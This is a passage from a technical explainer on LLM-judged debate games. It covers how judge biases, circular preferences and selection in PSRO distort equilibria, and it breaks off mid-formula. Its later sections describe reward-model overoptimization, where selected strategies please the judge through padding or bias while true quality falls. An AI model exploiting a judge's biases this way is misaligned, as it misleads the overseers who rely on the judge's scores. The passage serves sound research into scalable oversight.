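$$\hat u_i(s_i,s_{-i})=u_i(s_i,s_{-i})+k+g(s_{-i})+h(s_i),$$

where $k$ is a constant, $g$ depends only on what the other players do, and $h$ depends only on the player's own strategy. If the player switches from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, its judged payoff changes by

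$$u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i})+h(s_i')-h(s_i).$$

The terms $k$ and $g$ cancel, so if they are the only errors, the player's best responses are the same as in the target game. The term $h$ remains and can change the best responses.

When the speaking order is fixed, position bias adds a nearly constant amount to a player's payoffs. If the proposer always opens and the judge adds 0.14 to the payoff of whoever speaks first, every entry in the proposer's table rises by 0.14. The general limit on regret is then 0.28, but the actual regret is zero. The bias raises the proposer's payoff at equilibrium by 0.14 and doesn't change how either side argues.

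Real position bias is probably closer to a constant in log-odds than in payoff, but in the car debate such a bias still changes the equilibrium strategies very little. A position effect of 1 in log-odds, applied to every entry, raises the proposer's equilibrium payoff from 0.10 to 0.53, which would badly mislead an analyst about who wins. However, the proposer's use of logic rises only from 50% to 54%, and the opposer's stays at about 75%. These strategies have a NashConv of only about 0.01 on the original table.

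This holds only if the speaking order is fixed. If one of the instructions is to speak first whenever possible, the position bonus depends on the player's own strategy and becomes part of $h$.

A length bonus is part of $h$ because an instruction to be thorough produces more words than an instruction to be brief. In a zero-sum debate, the opposer's length bonus is deducted from the proposer's payoff. The proposer can't influence that deduction, so it doesn't change the proposer's choice. The same judge error may well change the opposer's choice, because the opposer's own instruction earns the bonus.

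Suppose a judge grades each debater separately and gives a sympathy point to anyone whose opponent is rude. A debater can't control whether its opponent is rude, so the point doesn't change anyone's best responses as long as each debater wants only a high grade for itself. But if the analyst subtracts one grade from the other to make the game zero-sum, the opponent's sympathy point lowers the rude debater's payoff, and the previously harmless error becomes a penalty for rudeness.

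Many errors also depend on the particular pairing, such as a judge that invents deals mainly when two hard bargainers meet. For these, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, give a sharper limit than $2\epsilon$. Their own games simulate attacks on computer networks, where each payoff requires many expensive runs, so they simulate some pairings and predict the rest. Let a player use its strategies with probabilities $p_i$ against an opponent with probabilities $q_j$, and let $b(i,j)$ be the error in the player's payoff. At an equilibrium of the estimated game,

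$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\max_i\Big(-\sum_j q_j\,b(i,j)\Big)+\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,b(i,j).$$

The first term is the largest amount by which the estimates underrate any of the player's options against this opponent. The second is the amount by which they overrate the player's current strategy. Errors in the opposite directions reduce regret or leave it unchanged, and errors against strategies that the opponent never uses have no effect. If $b$ depends only on the opponent's strategy, the two terms cancel and the limit is zero.

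In the car debate, the judge overrates an emotional proposer facing a logical opposer by 0.4. That pairing occurs in $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34$ of the debates at the judge's equilibrium, so the judge overrates the proposer's current payoff by 0.15. It doesn't underrate any of the proposer's other options, so the proposer's regret is at most 0.15. The same error makes the judge underrate logic for the opposer by 0.2 on average. But the opposer already uses logic three quarters of the time, so the judge also underrates its current payoff by 0.15, and its regret is at most 0.05. The two bounds add up to 0.2, which equals the NashConv on the panel's table.

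In Lanier and colleagues' 240 test runs, the sharper limit was also much closer to the true regret, typically overestimating it by a factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the limit of $2\epsilon$. The errors in those runs came from sampling and prediction, but Lanier and colleagues note that the sharper limit holds whatever the cause, including a misspecified model. An analyst needs the true payoffs to calculate it, so they can use it to explain why an equilibrium survived a judge's errors but not to certify one in advance.

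It also identifies the entries that need to be right, which are those that pair any strategy of either player with one the opponent uses. In the car debate, these are eight of the nine entries, all except authority against authority. With 20 instructions per side and three in use on each, they are 111 of the 400 entries. Errors in the other 289 can't increase regret at this equilibrium, but they may hide another equilibrium that the analyst would have preferred.

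### A complete reversal over a small difference

Two debaters can each write concisely or pad their speeches. In the target payoffs, which could come from human readers' votes, concise beats padded by 0.05, so it wins 52.5% of the debates. The judge adds a bonus of 0.10 for the longer text, close to the average of 0.09 that Mikhailov and colleagues measured. The numbers below are the proposer's payoffs.

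| Proposer against opposer | Target payoff | Judged payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Concise against concise | 0 | 0 |
| Concise against padded | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Padded against concise | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Padded against padded | 0 | 0 |

In the target game, each debater does better by writing concisely, whatever the other does. In the judged game, each does better by padding regardless, so the computed equilibrium moves from both always writing concisely to both always padding.

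The equilibrium changes abruptly when the bonus passes 0.05. A bonus of 0.04 would have had no effect on it, and a bonus of 0.06 has the same effect as one of 0.10. At exactly 0.05, the judge scores the strategies equally, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and the answer depends on how the solver breaks ties. A small average bias may therefore determine the equilibrium when the table's entries are close, so knowing the size of the bias is of little use without knowing the margins between those entries.

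Each player's regret is small, though. A debater that switched to concise speeches against a padded opponent would gain only 0.05 in target payoff, so regret is 0.05, compared with the general limit of 0.20 and the sharper one of 0.10. Regret would stay at 0.05 even if the bonus were ten times larger, because the gain in target payoff from switching would be the same.

Whether the reversal matters therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know. A debater following the judge's equilibrium would lose one debate in forty that it could have won. But an analyst who concluded that competition pushes language models towards padding would be wrong about every debate at equilibrium. Checking the reversal with human readers would also be expensive. With one verdict per debate, the standard error of the average payoff over $n$ debates is about $1/\sqrt n$, so a difference of 0.05 reaches two standard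 errors only after about 1,600 debates.

### When the bias raises the counter-strategy

A bonus can have a less intuitive effect in a game with no single best strategy. Suppose debaters choose between attacking the opponent, citing evidence and telling a story. Evidence defeats attacks, attacks defeat stories and stories defeat evidence, as in rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. At equilibrium in the target game, each side uses each style a third of the time.

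If the judge awards points instead of verdicts and gives an extra $b$ points, where $b < 1$, to any debater that uses rock, the proposer's judged payoffs are as follows.

| Proposer (rows) against opposer (columns) | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 + b | 1 + b |
| Paper | 1 − b | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 − b | 1 | 0 |

One would naturally expect the debaters to use more rock. To find out, let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors at equilibrium. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is 0, and every style in use must earn exactly that. For paper this means $r(1-b)-s=0$, and for scissors it means $p-r(1+b)=0$. The three shares add up to 1, which gives

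$$r=\frac13,\qquad p=\frac{1+b}{3},\qquad s=\frac{1-b}{3}.$$

The bonus leaves the share of rock unchanged. It raises the share of paper, which defeats rock, and lowers the share of scissors, which rock defeats. If everyone still used each style a third of the time, the bonus would make rock earn more than the other styles. The opponents' mixture has to remove that advantage, so it contains more paper and fewer scissors.

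With $b=0.3$, the shares are 33%, 43% and 23%. An analyst who suspected the judge of favouring paper because of its 43% share would be investigating the wrong style. The analyst could not detect the bias from the equilibrium payoffs either, since all three styles earn the same judged payoff at equilibrium.

The damage is again moderate when measured by the target payoffs. Against this mixture, paper earns $r-s=0.1$, scissors earns $p-r=0.1$ and rock earns $s-p=-0.2$. The mixture earns 0 against itself, so each player's regret is 0.1. Every entry is within 0.3 of its target, so the general limit on regret is 0.6. The sharper limit is exactly 0.1, equal to the actual regret.

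As the bonus $b$ rises towards 1, scissors gradually disappears, but the share of rock stays at a third. Once $b$ passes 1, rock can't lose any judged debate, and its share jumps to 100%. The target regret rises from about a third to 1, because an opponent that always uses rock loses every time to paper. An analyst who tested a slightly smaller bonus and saw no change in the share of rock would have had no warning of the jump.

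### What survives a change of judge

If the strategies stay the same, a small change in the payoffs changes regret only slightly. The same is true of the value of a zero-sum game, which is the highest expected payoff the proposer can guarantee itself. If no entry in the payoff matrix changes by more than $\epsilon$, the value changes by at most $\epsilon$, because each side can still play its old mixture and guarantee a payoff within $\epsilon$ of what it had before. A constant bias in every entry shifts the value by the full amount of the bias. In a symmetric zero-sum game, comparing the values computed from two judges doesn't show whether the judges agree, because both values are zero however much the payoffs differ.

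Small payoff errors can still change the equilibrium strategies a lot. Nie and colleagues proved this with a simple construction. Dividing all the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors by a thousand leaves each move with an equilibrium share of a third. Replacing those tiny payoffs with zeros changes none of them by more than 0.001, but it makes every strategy an equilibrium. Many solvers then return a corner of that set, such as playing rock all the time, so rock's share can go from a third to 100%. Nie and colleagues were studying how to train language models to solve games, where a solver's answers are unstable targets for the model to imitate.

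Judged debates can also produce nearly flat payoff tables, for instance when the judge already knows the answer. The small remaining differences may be mostly noise and bias, which then determine the equilibrium. Regret will be low because the debaters' strategies barely affect their payoffs, so low regret on a flat table is not evidence that the analyst has found how people or models ought to argue.

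In general-sum games, low regret can also hide a real loss. The earlier game between careful and aggressive debaters had two equilibria: both debaters are careful and get 8, or both are aggressive and get 5. If the judge adds 1.2 points to every aggressive debater's grade, switching to aggressive against a careful opponent yields 8.2 instead of 7. The careful equilibrium then disappears, and the solver can find only the aggressive one, where each debater's true grade is 5 rather than 8.

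That equilibrium has zero regret in the target game, because it is an equilibrium there too. Yet each debater is 3 points worse off than if both were careful. A guarantee about regret doesn't prevent this, since regret measures only what one player could gain by changing strategy alone. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note that small changes in payoffs can add or remove equilibria, and their result, which holds in both directions, helps here. In the judged game, a careful debater could gain only 0.2 by turning aggressive, so the careful pair is still an approximate equilibrium, and an analyst who listed approximate equilibria would have found it.

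### Smoothed equilibria

One way to avoid sudden jumps is to compute a solution in which players usually choose better strategies but sometimes choose worse ones. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium, which Wellman and colleagues mention as one of several alternatives to Nash equilibrium that an analyst can apply to an empirical game. In the most common version, the logit equilibrium, a player uses strategy $i$ with probability

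$$\frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda u_k}},$$

where $u_i$ is the strategy's average payoff against what the other players do, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. At $\lambda=0$ they choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the padding example, concise is better by 0.05 in the target payoffs and worse by 0.05 in the judged ones, whatever the other side does. With $\lambda=10$, the share of concise speeches falls from 62% to 38%, whereas without smoothing it would fall from 100% to zero. The solution still favours the wrong style, but it is recognisable as a near tie. With $\lambda=100$, the share falls from 99% to 1%, almost the same as without smoothing.

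Smoothing reduces the harm from this judge's errors, but a smoothed player makes mistakes even when the judge is perfect. At $\lambda=10$, each debater's target regret would be 0.019 with correct payoffs and 0.031 with the judge's payoffs, compared with 0 and 0.05 for the Nash equilibrium.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, smoothing can even change which style appears to benefit. With $b=0.3$ and $\lambda=1$, the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 39%, 33% and 28%, so rock, the favoured style, is the most common. Paper overtakes rock at a $\lambda$ of about 3.3, and with $\lambda=10$ the shares are 35%, 42% and 23%. When players respond only weakly to payoffs, the bonus attracts them to rock, but too few choose paper to counter it.

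Unlike Nash equilibrium, logit equilibrium is also sensitive to the scale of the payoffs. If a judge halves every payoff, the logit equilibrium changes as if $\lambda$ had been halved. Judges often shrink margins, for instance when an analyst averages the verdicts of a strongly position-biased judge over both orders. The payoff table doesn't determine the right $\lambda$, so it makes sense to compute the equilibrium for several values. If the leading strategy changes with $\lambda$, or differs from the one at the Nash equilibrium, the analyst should be wary of naming a winner.

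### Evidence from real dialogues

How far the equilibrium moves in practice when the judge changes is an open question. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to score the same dialogues with different judges, solve each payoff table and compare the equilibria.

The nearest case is the scam-call study, in which Basta and colleagues solved a separate table for each of three models. At equilibrium, the baiter's most common tactic with DeepSeek was to answer with questions, which it did 72% of the time. With GPT-4 it was to make up information (54%), and with Mixtral it was to stall (29%). The value of the game to the scammer was 0 with DeepSeek, 0.07 with GPT-4 and 0.98 with Mixtral. But the same model was used to choose both sides' tactics, write their lines and check the calls for personal details, so changing the model changed the conversations as well as how they were judged.

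Sampling noise may also explain part of the difference. Each table has 100 entries, and the models learned to prefer certain tactics, so the data are spread very unevenly. DeepSeek's baiter used some tactics in only about 0.1% of roughly 4,200 turns, which leaves about four turns per tactic to cover ten entries. Basta and colleagues add that other weights in their scoring formula might give different equilibria. The 15 points for hanging up are a good candidate, since they go to one of the scammer's own tactics and can therefore change its choice. Basta and colleagues have released all 300 dialogues, so someone could have a second model read the same calls and then solve the tables again.

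Elasky and colleagues varied the judge but measured accuracy instead of equilibria. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. Removing instructions to be sceptical from the prompt of a 35-billion-parameter judge raised the score by about 0.08 in cases with a single speaker, but changed it by no more than 0.014 when a critic also spoke. With a 122-billion-parameter judge, removing the instructions made little difference in either case.

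This is mildly encouraging for debates, since it suggests that an opposing speaker makes the verdicts less dependent on the judge's prompt. But two judges with the same overall accuracy can be wrong about different pairings, and their equilibria could then be very different. This may have happened in Moniri and colleagues' tournament, where one match had a different winner under a second judge. A change of that kind reversed the equilibrium in the padding example. Moniri and colleagues ranked the models by wins and did not compute the equilibrium under either judge.

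## When the judge's preferences run in a circle

The three styles in the biased rock-paper-scissors game already countered one another, and the bonus changed their shares. A judge can also have circular preferences among strategies that don't counter one another, which turns a game with one best strategy into one where the players have to randomise.

Suppose two debaters choose from the same strategies and swap roles halfway through each pairing's debates, so that a strategy's payoff is its wins minus its losses. If the judge ranks the strategies consistently, one of them beats or ties all the others, and both debaters using it every time is an equilibrium. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strategy loses to another, and the equilibrium is mixed. But if a fourth strategy, D, beats all three, both debaters using D every time is an equilibrium despite the circle.

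A circle can reflect real strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' instructions. Checking every claim may beat making bold claims, which beats telling a modest story, which beats checking every claim because it gives the fact-checker nothing to attack. Debaters in that game should choose among the three instructions at random. But if the judge compares the first pair on accuracy, the second on energy and the third on charm, this random mixture may only reflect the judge's changing standards.

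A game can have a mixed equilibrium even if the judge's preferences don't run in a circle. The car debate had a mixed equilibrium because proposing differed from opposing. If each instruction spends half its debates in each role, logic beats authority by 0.2 and emotion by 0.1, and emotion beats authority by 0.1, so a debater who had to use one instruction in both roles would always choose logic.

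### Splitting the margins

Any complete table of margins splits into a part that one rating per strategy explains and a cyclic remainder. In an invented example, a precise debater beats a vivid one by 0.4, a vivid debater beats a brief one by 0.4, and a brief debater beats a precise one by 0.1. Each strategy's rating is the average of its row, counting the zero against itself. That gives 0.1 for precise, 0 for vivid and −0.1 for brief. With rows and columns in that order, the split is

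$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4&-0.1\\-0.4&0&0.4\\0.1&-0.4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1&0.2\\-0.1&0&0.1\\-0.2&-0.1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3&-0.3\\-0.3&0&0.3\\0.3&-0.3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix on the right contains the differences between ratings, and the second is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.3. The preferences run in a circle because 0.3 exceeds the rating gap of 0.2 between precise and brief. If the stakes were only 0.1, precise would beat both others and the equilibrium would be pure.

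At equilibrium, each debater is precise 44% of the time, vivid 11% and brief 44%. An analyst who looked only at ratings would have dropped the lowest-rated strategy, even though it is as common as the highest-rated one.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version of this split, the Hodge decomposition. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues that separated zero-sum games into transitive and cyclic parts.

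Whether a judge looks consistent depends on the units. Suppose A leads B by 1 in log-odds, B leads C by 1, and A leads C by 2. One rating per strategy explains these leads perfectly. The corresponding payoff margins are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, and fitting ratings to them leaves a remainder of about 0.05, which comes from the logistic curve rather than the judge. It therefore makes sense to look for inconsistency in log-odds and to solve the game in payoffs.

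### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu and colleagues tested two OpenAI judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on answers to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions for chatbots. They chose four triples of chatbots. The triples differed in whether the first chatbot was far ahead of the second and whether the second was far ahead of the third. For each instruction, the judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the resulting win probabilities.

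Their hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three results don't fit a single ranking. A probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, so the measure includes cases where A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Their soft measure uses two of the probabilities to predict the third. If A beats C with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the curve behind Elo ratings gives A a 0.73 probability of beating B. The soft measure is the average distance, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, between these predictions and the judge's own probabilities.

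| Quality gaps in the triple | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| First large, second small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| First small, second large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were contradictory about twice as often when all three chatbots were close in quality, and its soft score rose from 0.112 to 0.143. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a much higher rate of contradiction throughout, but most of the difference disappears without the tie band. Its soft score, which doesn't depend on the band, stayed at about 0.26. So the weaker judge's probabilities fit a single rating badly, but its preferences seldom ran in a circle.

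Position bias explains most of those ties. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of instructions, and two opposite verdicts average near 0.5. With GPT-4-Turbo and the three close chatbots, 67 of the 68 violations involved at least one verdict that depended on the order. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, because one violation remained among the 217 instructions with stable verdicts. One violation is thin evidence, but the count rose to 10 out of 181 when they told the judge to reason first, gave it a checklist and allowed ties.

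The remedies had mixed results. Judging in both orders, instead of one random order, cut GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. A checklist alone reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations from 68 to 64. Step-by-step reasoning made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the violations to 153. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that combining verdicts as probabilities helped more, lowering the violation rate in sets of five answers by 11 to 37 percentage points.

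An entry in a payoff table averages many verdicts, which removes most of these contradictions. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, they found no circle among 20 chatbots. They did find one when they used a single verdict per comparison, in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen. The result with averaging is only partly reassuring, because those 20 chatbots vary widely in quality, while the instructions on a debater's menu all go to the same model and may be much closer in quality.

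Xu and colleagues also fitted one rating per chatbot to all the pairings, which brought the ranking closer to human votes on Chatbot Arena. This suits a leaderboard, but in a game it would discard the cyclic part of the judge's preferences, including any real counters.

### Training the circles out

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove contradictions from a judge's training data. For each question, they drew a graph with an arrow between every two answers, pointing both ways if the verdict changed with the order in which the judge saw them. They then looked for groups in which the arrows lead from any answer to every other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by wins and kept only the judgments that agreed with the ranking. Overall, they kept about 80% of the data.

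A small Qwen model trained on the filtered data put 50.5% of answers in such groups, down from 64.3% with the unfiltered data. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so it mattered which judgments were removed. Agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6 percentage points, from 66.5% to 67.1%. A judge can evidently become much more consistent without becoming much more accurate, since even a judge that always prefers the longer text never contradicts itself.

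Yu and colleagues report higher percentages than Xu and colleagues, but the two sets of percentages measure different things. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers in perfect order, except that it prefers the last to the first. Yu and colleagues' measure is then 100%, because a chain of preferences leads from each answer to every other, yet only 5 of the 35 possible triples form a circle.

This filter assumes that the answers to one question can be ranked consistently, which is reasonable for fixed texts. In a game, however, a debater's text changes with its opponent, so applying the filter to strategies could delete the counter-strategies that the analyst is looking for.

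### Measurements from 2026

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four older judges, including GPT-4o-mini, compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples of summaries ran in a circle, compared with 25% for a judge that chooses at random. The circles were concentrated in a few documents. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one, and on the worst document 30% of Mistral Small's triples were circular. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the circles did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones.

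Transitivity violations can be more common on long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports them in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, the most recent models in these studies, alongside four small open models on school texts and student essays. It counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the two texts. The rate of pure circles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts. Nearly all the violations of transitivity had two ties and one clear preference. This pattern can be sensible, because a judge may be unable to separate A from B or B from C, yet see that A is better than C. None of these studies tested a flagship model from 2026.

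Brocai and Becker conclude that inconsistency on close pairs is mostly harmless, because it hardly affects the ranking of 200 texts. It affects an equilibrium more, as in the padding example, because an equilibrium depends on the few best strategies, which are likely to be close to each other.

Averaging repeated judgments doesn't remove every contradiction. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a model's answers came from one ranking plus noise, and it usually picked A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly every test, the models picked A over C less often than that, by more than chance would explain, even with the prompt and the order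 of the options held fixed.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Condorcet showed how this can produce a circle. If a judge uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. Collecting more votes would only make the circle more certain. Chawla and colleagues used short, fixed items, so it is unknown how often this happens with debate transcripts. A panel of human readers with different tastes can produce the same pattern, and if the panel's vote is the target payoff, the game's payoffs should include that circle.

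### Rating models by an equilibrium

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) rates models using a three-player game built from preference data. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model to answer it. The king's payoff runs from −1 to +1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers its model's answer. The rebel gets the negative of that, or −1 if it picked the same model as the king. The prompt player gets the size of the preference, whichever side it favours, and so looks for prompts that separate the two models.

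A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king switched to that model while the other players kept to the equilibrium. At an exact equilibrium, no rating is above zero, and every model the king uses has a rating of zero.

The purpose is to keep duplicates from changing the ratings. Suppose one model beats another by 0.5 on a coding prompt and loses by 0.5 on a writing prompt. They tie on average, but three more copies of the coding prompt would put the first model ahead by 0.3. In the game, a copy gives the prompt player nothing new. That player can divide the original prompt's probability between the original and its copies, which leaves every other player's payoffs unchanged.

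The game may have several equilibria, however, and duplicates can affect which one a solver finds. Many methods start by giving every option equal probability, so with one copy of prompt A and ten of prompt B, A starts at 1/11 instead of 1/2. Liu, Gemp and colleagues therefore chose a starting point that treats identical options as one. They tested it on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By 250 copies, Gemini had fallen far down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking at 500 copies. The method does not guarantee the same stability for prompts that are only nearly identical, though the rankings changed gradually with these.

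All the preferences in that experiment came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also ranked first. Liu, Gemp and colleagues warn that the model may favour its own answers and that the results are not an objective assessment. Immunity to duplicates does not correct biased verdicts. The game may even increase their effect on the ratings, because the prompt player earns as much from a gap created by the judge's bias as from a real difference in quality, and a small set of prompts that separate the leading models has a large influence on the ratings.

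### Testing whether a circle is real

To find the source of a circle, an analyst can repeat the comparisons while changing one thing at a time. The easiest check is to give the judge the same transcripts with the debaters' labels and the order of the answers swapped. If the circle disappears when the results from the two orders are averaged, it came from the presentation.

The next step is to test the circle on fresh transcripts, with each side speaking first in half of them. Three equally good strategies will appear to form a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of winners are circles. A second batch would repeat the same circle by chance one time in eight. Fresh data are especially important when the circle was found by searching many strategies, since 20 strategies make 1,140 triples.

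The preferences form a circle only if all three margins hold, so the weakest margin determines how many debates are needed. In the example, the weakest margin is 0.1, for brief against precise, and it takes about 400 debates for that margin to reach two standard errors.

A circle that survives may still come from one judge's stable contradictions. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could contradict itself the same way in every run, so agreement between runs is separate from consistency within a run. In their tests on triage and housing cases, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen the most stable between runs. The analyst therefore needs a second judge from another model family to read the same transcripts. If the second judge also finds the circle, it more likely reflects a real counter, though this isn't certain because judges share many biases. If the second judge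 doesn't find it, human readers can settle the weakest pairing.

It also helps to run some debates in which neither side sees the other's speeches. Each strategy then produces the same kind of text against every opponent, so any remaining circle comes from how the judge compares texts. If the circle disappears, it depended on the replies, as it often would if the strategies really countered one another.

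The checks may take more work than the answer is worth. Suppose both debaters in the example are always precise. If the circle is real, each has a regret of 0.1. If it isn't, and precise actually beats brief by 0.05, each has a regret of 0, whereas the mixed equilibrium would give each a regret of 0.07.

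## Strategies selected because they please the judge

The errors described so far apply to a fixed set of strategies. PSRO adds to that set, and at each step it keeps the candidate with the highest judged payoff. A candidate can score highest because it argues well, because it was lucky in its debates, or because the judge overrates it, and PSRO can't distinguish these cases. The strategies it adds are therefore overrated on average, even if the judge's errors average zero over all possible instructions.

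The more the judge overrates the strategies used at a judged equilibrium, the greater a player's regret, and a search brings overrated strategies into use. An analyst who found the judge accurate on the original menu has also learned less than it seems, because the strategies the search adds are not a random sample of instructions.

### Twenty equal candidates

Suppose a search drafts 20 new instructions for the proposer, all as good as the current one. The analyst tests each in 400 debates scored +1 or −1, for a total of 8,000 debates, so each average has a standard error of 0.05. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the winner will look about 0.09 better than it is, which is nearly the whole value of the car debate. This error grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 0.13 with 100.

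PSRO normally stops when no candidate beats the current solution. If 20 candidates are all only as good as the current solution, the chance that none appears to beat it is about one in a million, even if the analyst knows the current payoff exactly. The search would therefore keep adding strategies after it had solved the game.

Fresh transcripts remove the problem. If the winner plays another 400 debates and the analyst discards the first 400, its expected lead is zero. PSRO needs new debates for the winner anyway, for its pairings with strategies that the current solution doesn't use. Copying the search's own scores into the rest of the row saves money but keeps the inflated lead.

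### A bias that survives re-scoring

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a rule for how much. Let $X$ be a candidate's true payoff and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed. A candidate's expected true lead over the average candidate is then its apparent lead multiplied by

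$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

The same rule works with two sources of error. Suppose that the candidates' true payoffs, the sampling error and the judge's stable bias each have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 20 candidates then looks 0.16 better than the average one, and each source accounts for a third of that lead. Rescoring the winner on fresh transcripts removes the sampling error and leaves a lead of 0.11, half of which is bias. More debates with the same judge won't reduce that bias. Separating it from the true advantage requires a second judge or human readers.

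The effect of a judge's bias grows in later rounds. In one of Gemp and colleagues' searches, a language model continues a ranked list of instructions. If the judge favors length, the list will run from terse to wordy, and the model will probably continue it with an even wordier instruction.

Meanwhile, true quality gets harder to improve. Suppose that after a few rounds the standard deviation among new candidates is only 0.01 for true quality but still 0.05 for the judge's bias. The highest-scoring of 20 candidates would then appear to gain 0.095, even with no sampling noise, but only 0.004 of this would be real. An analyst who saw steady gains of about 0.1 per round could not tell from them that the debaters had almost stopped improving.

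### What happened to reward models

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect for single responses to a prompt. Human ratings were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimize for a proxy's score, and measured how the gold score changed.

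With best-of-n, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d^2=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the responses from the model's ordinary output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises to a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. If the peak were at 20 candidates, the gain would vanish at about 9,700. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

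Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, with a slightly different formula, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the gold scores. A larger model writing the responses gained less from selection but over-optimised no more than a smaller one.

The fall matters most because independent errors of the kind described above can't produce it. Under that rule, a higher judged score always means a higher expected true score, though the difference is smaller than it appears. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors violated the rule's assumptions or something else was also going wrong. Padding is a plausible example in debates, since it raises the judged payoff while lowering the target payoff.

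A proxy improves slowly with more training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained newer proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of human raters. The gain from optimising grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase added less than the one before.

Choosing the best of 20 is a mild search by these standards. But PSRO repeats the choice every round and can start from the last round's winners, so the selection accumulates. This makes it more like reinforcement learning than a single best-of-n selection.

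### Selection in a tree of debates

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-n Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested how selection by a weak judge affects the players in a debate. A proposer answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and in some versions the proposer replies. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct. A program could check the answer to every question, so the team could compare the proposer's win rate with its accuracy.

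The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning turned off, for both debaters. The judge was the smaller open model Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no". The proposer's payoff was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" and "no". The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. The team picked questions on which Sonnet succeeded in more than 5% but no more than 60% of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

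For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals to every critique. This took about 52,500 calls and cost about \$500, while the judging cost about \$3. The result was a finite game tree with a payoff at every ending.

The team could then vary how hard each player optimised without generating any more text. If a player draws $n$ times from a pool of $N$ candidates, with replacement, and keeps the best draw, the candidate with rank $r$ (where rank $N$ is the best) is chosen with probability

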